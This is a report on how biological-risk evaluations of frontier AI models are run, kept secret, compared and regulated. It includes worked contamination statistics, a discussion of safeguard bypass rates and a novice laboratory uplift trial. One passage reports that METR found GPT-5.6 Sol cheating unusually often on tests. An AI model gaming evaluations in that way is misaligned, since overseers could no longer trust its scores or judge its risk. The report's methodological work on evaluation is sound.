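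The AI Evaluator Forum proposed stronger protection in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering result. It also rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers how to separate the organisation that pays from the one that evaluates. Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund from which a third body hires the evaluators. An evaluator would then have less to lose by annoying any one company, although it would still need that company's cooperation to get access to the model.

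### Protecting the questions

Even an independent test stops being useful if its questions leak, so SecureBio adds several protections that go beyond AEF-1. It regularly checks whether models do better on the shared questions than on its holdout sets. Using a holdout set can expose its questions, because they pass through the developer's servers unless the evaluator can run the model on its own computers. An agreement that the developer won't store the questions reduces this risk.

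SecureBio also adds a canary string to its tests, a unique sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else. If a web search finds the string, someone has probably published the file. If a model can complete the string from its first half, the file was probably in the training data. Developers can also search for the string and remove any document that contains it before training. The method fails when someone copies a question without the string, so finding no match doesn't prove that the questions are still secret.

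When SecureBio runs a private test for developers, it doesn't give them the solutions or other scoring information. Its contracts forbid training on any part of its tests, but a developer that broke this rule would still have to work out the answers. A multiple-response question with five statements has 31 possible answers if at least one statement must be selected (2⁵ − 1), and only one of those answers is correct. The Virology Capabilities Test is less protected because OpenAI scores its own runs of it and so presumably has the answer key. A holdout set is especially valuable for a test that developers can score themselves.

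SecureBio also reports only overall statistics, so that developers can't identify the questions their models missed and train for them. But two averages aren't enough to calculate the uncertainty in one model's lead over another. SecureBio could help by publishing counts of how often two models agreed, which wouldn't identify the questions.

### A high score on the shared questions

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has 300 virology questions that it shares with developers and 100 that it keeps private. The evaluator tests a new model on both sets. It also has results from five older models trained before anyone outside the evaluator had seen any of the questions.

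| | Shared questions | Holdout questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 72% | 54% | 18 points |
| Average of older models | 50% | 44% | 6 points |

The new model's 18-point gap has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. But the older models also did 6 points better on the shared questions, which they couldn't have memorised. This suggests that those questions are easier, which leaves 12 points of the new model's gap to explain.

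To check whether those 12 points could be chance, the evaluator can subtract the older models' average from the new model's result on each question. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.45 in both sets, the standard error is

0.45 × √(1/300 + 1/100) = 0.052, or 5.2 points

The unexplained gap is about 2.3 standard errors, which is decent evidence that the new model has an advantage on the shared questions.

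The result doesn't prove that the developer cheated. A copy of the questions may have reached the training data by accident, or the developer may have tuned its prompts on the shared set. The holdout set may also contain more questions of a kind the new model is bad at, such as those with images. The evaluator could investigate by rewording some of the shared questions without changing their difficulty. If the model scores about 12 points lower on the reworded questions, it has probably memorised the originals. If its score stays the same, the two sets may differ in content.

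The gap also does not show that the model is harmless. It still scored 54% on the private questions, compared with 44% for the older models. If the 12 points came from contamination, its uncontaminated score on the shared questions would be about 60%. An evaluator deciding whether the model needs safeguards should use the holdout result rather than discard the whole test.

A small gap wouldn't prove the shared questions are uncontaminated either. If the model had memorised the answers to 15 of them, its score would rise by at most 5 points. The comparison has a standard error of 5.2 points, so it has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 15 points. The holdout questions might also have leaked, in which case both scores would be too high and the gap could disappear.

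### Who runs the test and who approves the report

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), writing from the developers' side, says an outside group might check the developer's work, apply its own methods or supply expertise the developer lacks. Repeating the developer's test is the most direct way to check a published score. Outside groups usually repeat only results that raise concerns, such as surprising ones or those close to a threshold. To do this, they need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and rubrics, which are often hard to get. Biologists who help a developer design its tests may improve them, but this doesn't check the score. A claim that outsiders "tested" a model should therefore specify what they did.

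Developers and evaluators also disagree about access. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving outsiders only the minimum information necessary, while the AI Evaluator Forum asks in its letter for the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. More access makes it easier to find the best settings for a model and to notice faults in the test, but it also means that more people could leak trade secrets or a model that lacks safeguards.

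METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The post still reported Sol's unusually frequent cheating, so OpenAI didn't use this power to suppress that embarrassing result. But readers can't tell whether an evaluator has softened a draft to get it approved, and they never see a report that a developer blocks. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential information but doesn't let them veto the report. METR has used the AEF-1 checklist for another report, on frontier risks, so an evaluator's terms can vary, and readers should check them for each publication.

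A developer can also use an outside scorer for a test it wrote itself, as OpenAI has done for some problems in GeneBench-Pro, one of its biology benchmarks. Outside scoring makes it harder for a developer to grade its own model generously. But the developer still knows what the test contains and could train its models on similar tasks, an advantage that competitors taking the same test wouldn't have.

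NIST's testing programme, launched in July 2026, avoids this problem because NIST supplies the hidden data itself. NIST will also publish the results, according to the American National Standards Institute. This is probably the best of the arrangements described here for ranking models, although it depends on developers choosing to submit them. Genomics is one of the programme's first subjects, but a good result there would be little evidence of whether a model could help someone with the practical virology problems that worry biosecurity evaluators.

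AEF-1 has rules about funding and redaction, but it doesn't make scores comparable by itself. Two evaluators could both follow it and still choose different questions, harnesses and grading rules. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes outside evaluators' results difficult to compare.

### Secret questions and outside checks

The more secret a test is, the harder it is for outsiders to find its mistakes. Hundreds of researchers might notice a few wrong answers in a public test's answer key, while only the evaluator and a small group of reviewers could notice them in a private one. Secrecy could also hide a badly worded question, or a harness that doesn't suit one developer's models.

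One reply is selective disclosure, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's approach of withholding only the sensitive parts. According to UK AISI's summary, this helps to prevent misuse and contamination. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators explain why they developed the test, which risks it addresses and the contexts in which its results apply. Outsiders can then judge whether the test suits its purpose, but they still have to take the evaluator's word that the answers are correct and that the model scored 54%.

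A second evaluator with secure access to the questions could check those things by rerunning the test. Evaluators could also publish non-hazardous questions once they replace them. Outsiders could then look for errors in the questions behind past scores, while the current questions stay private.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes shared third-party test runners, organisations to which companies could submit their internal tests. A runner would keep the questions private and distribute the results. In biology, it could give Anthropic's private set of 33 questions to OpenAI's and Google's models, using the same settings. Until such organisations exist, developers could agree on shared methods for running open benchmarks and sign a joint report that covers both current and older models.

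The proposal cites Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part even though testing is voluntary. The comparison may be too optimistic for biological tests, because a good crash rating benefits a car maker, whereas a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge could bring a developer more scrutiny and more expensive safeguards. Developers with the most worrying models might therefore have the least reason to volunteer.

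### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, including the September 2026 pledge by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Some states have begun to legislate. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two laws in September, one setting standards for independent verification organisations and one creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise on whether to require embedded evaluators and whether to define an adequate audit.

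The EU's Code of Practice describes situations in which signatories need independent assessments. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on who is qualified to carry them out. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the resulting report, which covers evaluators' qualifications and independence, much as AEF-1 does.

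None of these measures appears to require a common biological test. One developer could pass an audit using the Virology Capabilities Test and another using its own private questions. To make the scores comparable, a regulator would also have to specify the version of the test, the settings, the grading and the treatment of refusals. It would have to update those rules as models improved, because a test written into law could become saturated long before legislators replaced it.

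## The NTI and Concordia AI working group: what comparable scores can and cannot show

Even if a law required every developer to run the same biological test, regulators would still have to decide what the scores meant. In August 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, launched the AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice to work on this problem. The group brings together evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, with technical input from SecureBio. According to NTI, evaluators in these places have developed their methods in parallel, with little technical exchange, so findings about the same model can appear to conflict.

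The group is working on four questions: when results are comparable, which capabilities matter for biological risk, whether existing tests are valid and reliable, and how much each kind of finding can contribute to a decision. Its work covers general-purpose models, specialised biological models and combinations of the two.

NTI has promised to publish the group's findings and a minimum set of voluntary reporting rules. The planned products include a research agenda, a taxonomy of evaluations and a reporting template that would probably overlap with the STREAM checklist by McCaslin and colleagues. In a planned exercise, members will also consider the same finding and decide what they would do about safeguards or release. If two members disagree, the exercise should show whether they read the evidence differently, had different attackers in mind or set different thresholds for action. The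 group does not appear to have published any of these products yet.

Members join by invitation, and NTI doesn't publish their names. They may discuss only public information, which rules out private test questions and unpublished results. The group won't certify models, audit developers' safety frameworks or make release decisions. These limits probably make it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to take part. But if a developer doesn't publish the answer format or the number of runs, the group's rules prevent it from asking for them, so it can only point out the gap.

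### When two tests disagree

NTI's main claim about comparability is that good reporting can show whether two evaluators used the same system and procedure, but can't establish that two different tests measure the same capability. In a hypothetical example, two teams each publish a test of "laboratory troubleshooting". The first test gives the model a written description of a failed routine experiment and asks it to select the correct explanations. In the second, a student describes the failed experiment to the model in a chat, and graders check whether the student reaches the right solution. Both teams test the same versions of three models at the same effort setting, with no tools and no refusals.

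| Model | Written test | Chat test |
|---|---|---|
| J | 62% | 41% |
| K | 54% | 53% |
| L | 47% | 46% |

J comes first on the written test and last on the chat test. If the difference between any two scores has a standard error of 2.5 points, chance is very unlikely to explain why J and K swap places. Readers can also use the full reports to rule out different checkpoints or settings as the cause. They still can't tell which model is better at troubleshooting. J may know more biology but ask the student too few questions, or the two tests may cover different experiments.

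The teams could find out why the ranking reversed by turning the written test's problems into chats. If K beats J on those too, the format explains the reversal. If J stays ahead, the subject matter is the more likely explanation.

Agreement between two tests can also be misleading. With only three models, two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking one time in six. Using more models makes a chance match less likely, but newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so even scores on a biology test and a mathematics test will usually correlate. The evaluators should therefore check that the two troubleshooting tests agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a test of something else.

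Noise also weakens correlations. A standard correction from educational testing is

true correlation ≈ observed correlation / √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the tests' reliabilities, meaning how closely each test's scores agree with those from an equivalent version of itself. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.72. If both reliabilities are 0.9, the corrected figure is 0.8, so the tests probably measure somewhat different things. If both are 0.75, it is 0.96, and the tests may be two noisy measures of nearly the same ability.

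### Capability, safeguards and uplift

Results can also appear to conflict because the tests measure different things. Suppose model T scores 70% on a troubleshooting test with its safeguards off. With its safeguards on, it refuses 95 out of 100 dangerous prompts. In an uplift study, novices who use the safeguarded version do no better at a harmless laboratory task than novices with only the internet.

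All three results can be true. The 70% is evidence of what T can do, and it matters most if someone steals the model or gets past its safeguards. The refusal rate is evidence of how those safeguards handle the tested prompts, but it doesn't show that T lacks the knowledge. The uplift result depends on the participants, the task and the version of T they used. Trained biologists might have gained more from the same model, and a small study could have missed a real benefit.

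NTI emphasises that none of these evaluations measures biological risk directly. To conclude that risk has risen, an evaluator needs a threat model that specifies the attacker, the setting and the route to harm. They also need evidence that the capability would make the harm worse or remove an obstacle on that route. Two organisations could agree on all of T's scores and still disagree about the risk because one is worried about novices and the other about experts.

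Safeguard results are especially easy to overgeneralise because a developer may offer the same model with different levels of protection. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (GovAI, 2026) recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model. A report of this kind for T might include these invented figures.

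| Where people use T | Share of use | Dangerous prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 90% | 98% |
| API | 9% | 90% |
| Programme for vetted researchers | 1% | 40% |

T blocks about 97% of dangerous prompts when the results are weighted by use. But an attacker can choose the API, where 10% get through, five times the rate in the app. Letting 40% through for vetted researchers could be reasonable if the vetting works, but no test of the model can establish whether it does.

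Sometimes the configuration determines which model answers. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable falls back to the older Opus 4.8 for most biology and chemistry requests. For those requests, Opus 4.8's score is a better guide to the help an ordinary user gets than the score of the model behind Fable.

GovAI also wants developers to use shared benchmarks, publish how often safeguards block harmless prompts, and report how easily people can bypass them and what the model can then do. It acknowledges that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model itself and leave out others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine these into overall "safeguard levels". That would be convenient for regulators, but a single level could hide a weak route, as the 97% does, so developers should publish the separate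 results too.

Construct validity is also a problem for safeguard tests. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, an agent is asked to carry out a task in some evaluations and only to judge whether to accept it in others. An agent might recognise every hazardous task when asked to judge it, yet still carry some of them out when they are presented as ordinary requests.

### Epoch AI's review of developers' tests

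On 13 June 2025, Ho and Berg published their review of biological evaluations at eight AI developers. They examined whether the tests were strong evidence that a model could help an amateur develop a biological weapon. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind.

These percentages come from very few tests: four out of ten for Claude Opus 4, two out of four for o3 and o4-mini, and four out of five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also depend on how one counts. Ho and Berg treated four parts of LAB-Bench as a single evaluation, and counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share to 7 out of 13, or 54%. Their definition of a benchmark excluded automatically graded open-ended questions. Including those would raise OpenAI's share to three out of four.

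They found that most of the public benchmarks were close to saturation, with VCT as the main exception. The private evaluations were hard to interpret because details were missing. In one of Anthropic's trials, for example, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement, or 125%. Anthropic hadn't explained whether scores could go above 100%.

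Ho and Berg thought a low score was good evidence that a model added little risk, while a high score was ambiguous. Sceptics could object that an amateur using a high-scoring model would still lack hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory, and the tests hardly addressed either. Ho and Berg didn't find these objections decisive, because virologists don't seem to rank hands-on skill far above other obstacles and quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the tests made the danger plausible without providing strong evidence for it, and that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards as a precaution.

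Some of the review is now out of date. Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from four developers, including xAI, which now publishes VCT scores as SpaceXAI. VCT scores have also risen, though the test conditions may have differed. OpenAI gave no clear thresholds for individual tests in the reports that Ho and Berg read, but its GPT-5.6 card includes them. SecureBio's dashboard makes it easier to compare different companies' models. But disclosure remains uneven, and developers' private tests are still hard for outsiders to assess.

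Ho and Berg expected that answering the sceptics would require physical experiments. The largest public trial of this kind began 13 days after they published their review.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety filters. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model a type of virology work, and the main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks.

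Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be from about 1.6% to 17%. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%.

The interval is so wide because the tasks were much harder for novices than expected. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

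Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these results are not independent, because someone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they added this analysis in response to the small number of successes, it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would have been.

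These effects are modest for models that did so well on written tests. Hong and colleagues chose the models, which included o3, partly for their scores on VCT and other benchmarks. One possible explanation is that experts write the benchmark questions, while novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also often suggested incorrect DNA sequences or materials for one of the core tasks.

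The trial doesn't refute the benchmarks, because a model can give good troubleshooting advice without removing a novice's main obstacle. Suppose a project has two independent stages, and a novice has a 50% chance of passing the first and a 10% chance of passing the second. If AI raises the first chance to 90%, the chance of completing the project rises only from 5% to 9%. A trial with 153 people would probably miss that difference, even though the AI was very useful at one stage.

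Nor does the trial validate the benchmarks as predictors of uplift. That would require comparing people who use models with different scores, and these participants could switch freely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5 even became available partway through. A better design would randomly assign people to the internet alone, a low-scoring model or a high-scoring one. If 6.6% of one group succeed and twice as many succeed in another, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires roughly

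n ≈ 7.8 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 320

people in each group, or nearly 1,000 for all three. Easier tasks would reduce the number, but they might also be less relevant to the threat.

The results are also hard to apply to a real attacker. Hong and colleagues made the work easier by providing the laboratory and materials and dividing the work into separate tasks. But participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study the tasks outside the sessions. Newer models may also be more helpful than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

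### Questions based on the stages of a threat

Even a much larger trial couldn't measure the most important outcome, which is whether someone succeeds in building a biological weapon. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, told The Irish Times that biology can't be tested from end to end because nobody can run that test. Evaluators therefore have to infer the overall risk from partial tests.

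In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) tried to strengthen that argument by starting with the threat. Ten biosecurity experts helped them divide a generic bacterial threat into 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks, including practical matters such as avoiding detection. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote questions that an attacker might ask about each task. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that were easy to answer without AI, leaving 1,361. They later developed a benchmark of 1,010 prompts.

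This structure can reveal differences that a total score hides. In an example from the paper, two models answer ten groups of ten questions. One gets four right in every group and scores 40. The other gets everything right in five groups and nothing in the rest, and scores 50. In the paper, each group covers a different aspect of risk, such as accuracy or potential damage, but the same problem arises if each group represents a step that an attacker must complete. A novice who needs help with all ten steps might gain more from the model that scored 40, while the model that scored 50 would be more useful to someone who already knew how to do the five steps it couldn't help with. Liu and colleagues recommend a similar approach for agent benchmarks, with tasks that match the steps on a path to harm.

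In the third paper of the series, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) describe a trial run with one unnamed open-source model. Fifteen experts each rated roughly 200 to 400 of its answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them.

The ratings cover more than whether an answer is right, but they are still opinions about written answers. Nobody in the trial acted on the answers, so it didn't measure uplift. Experts may also be poor judges of what a novice would accept. A different panel might be stricter, so a fair comparison of two models would require the same experts to rate both sets of answers without knowing which model wrote them. That takes far more work than marking multiple-choice answers with a key.

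*BioVeil MATRIX*, a 2026 paper on the weaknesses of biological AI agents, credits the framework with using more realistic threat scenarios but criticises it for focusing on individual tasks and lacking an explicit scale for how serious the misuse has become. The framework's account of the threat could also be wrong. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody who develops such benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack, so developers have to rely on past cases and deduction.

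Some of the most useful detail can't be made public. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues give their list of 117 tasks only to vetted users, because it could serve as a blueprint. The Frontier Model Forum recommends sharing fully specified threat models only within trusted networks. The NTI and Concordia AI group is limited to public information, so it can connect test scores to threats only in outline.

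Evaluators who work under government contracts may be able to go further. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it had joined a consortium, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, to support the EU's AI Office. Other members include GovAI and Nemesys Insights, one of the two companies behind the threat framework. The consortium could run VCT and the framework's prompts on the same models. If the two ranked the models differently, the ratings for each stage might show why.
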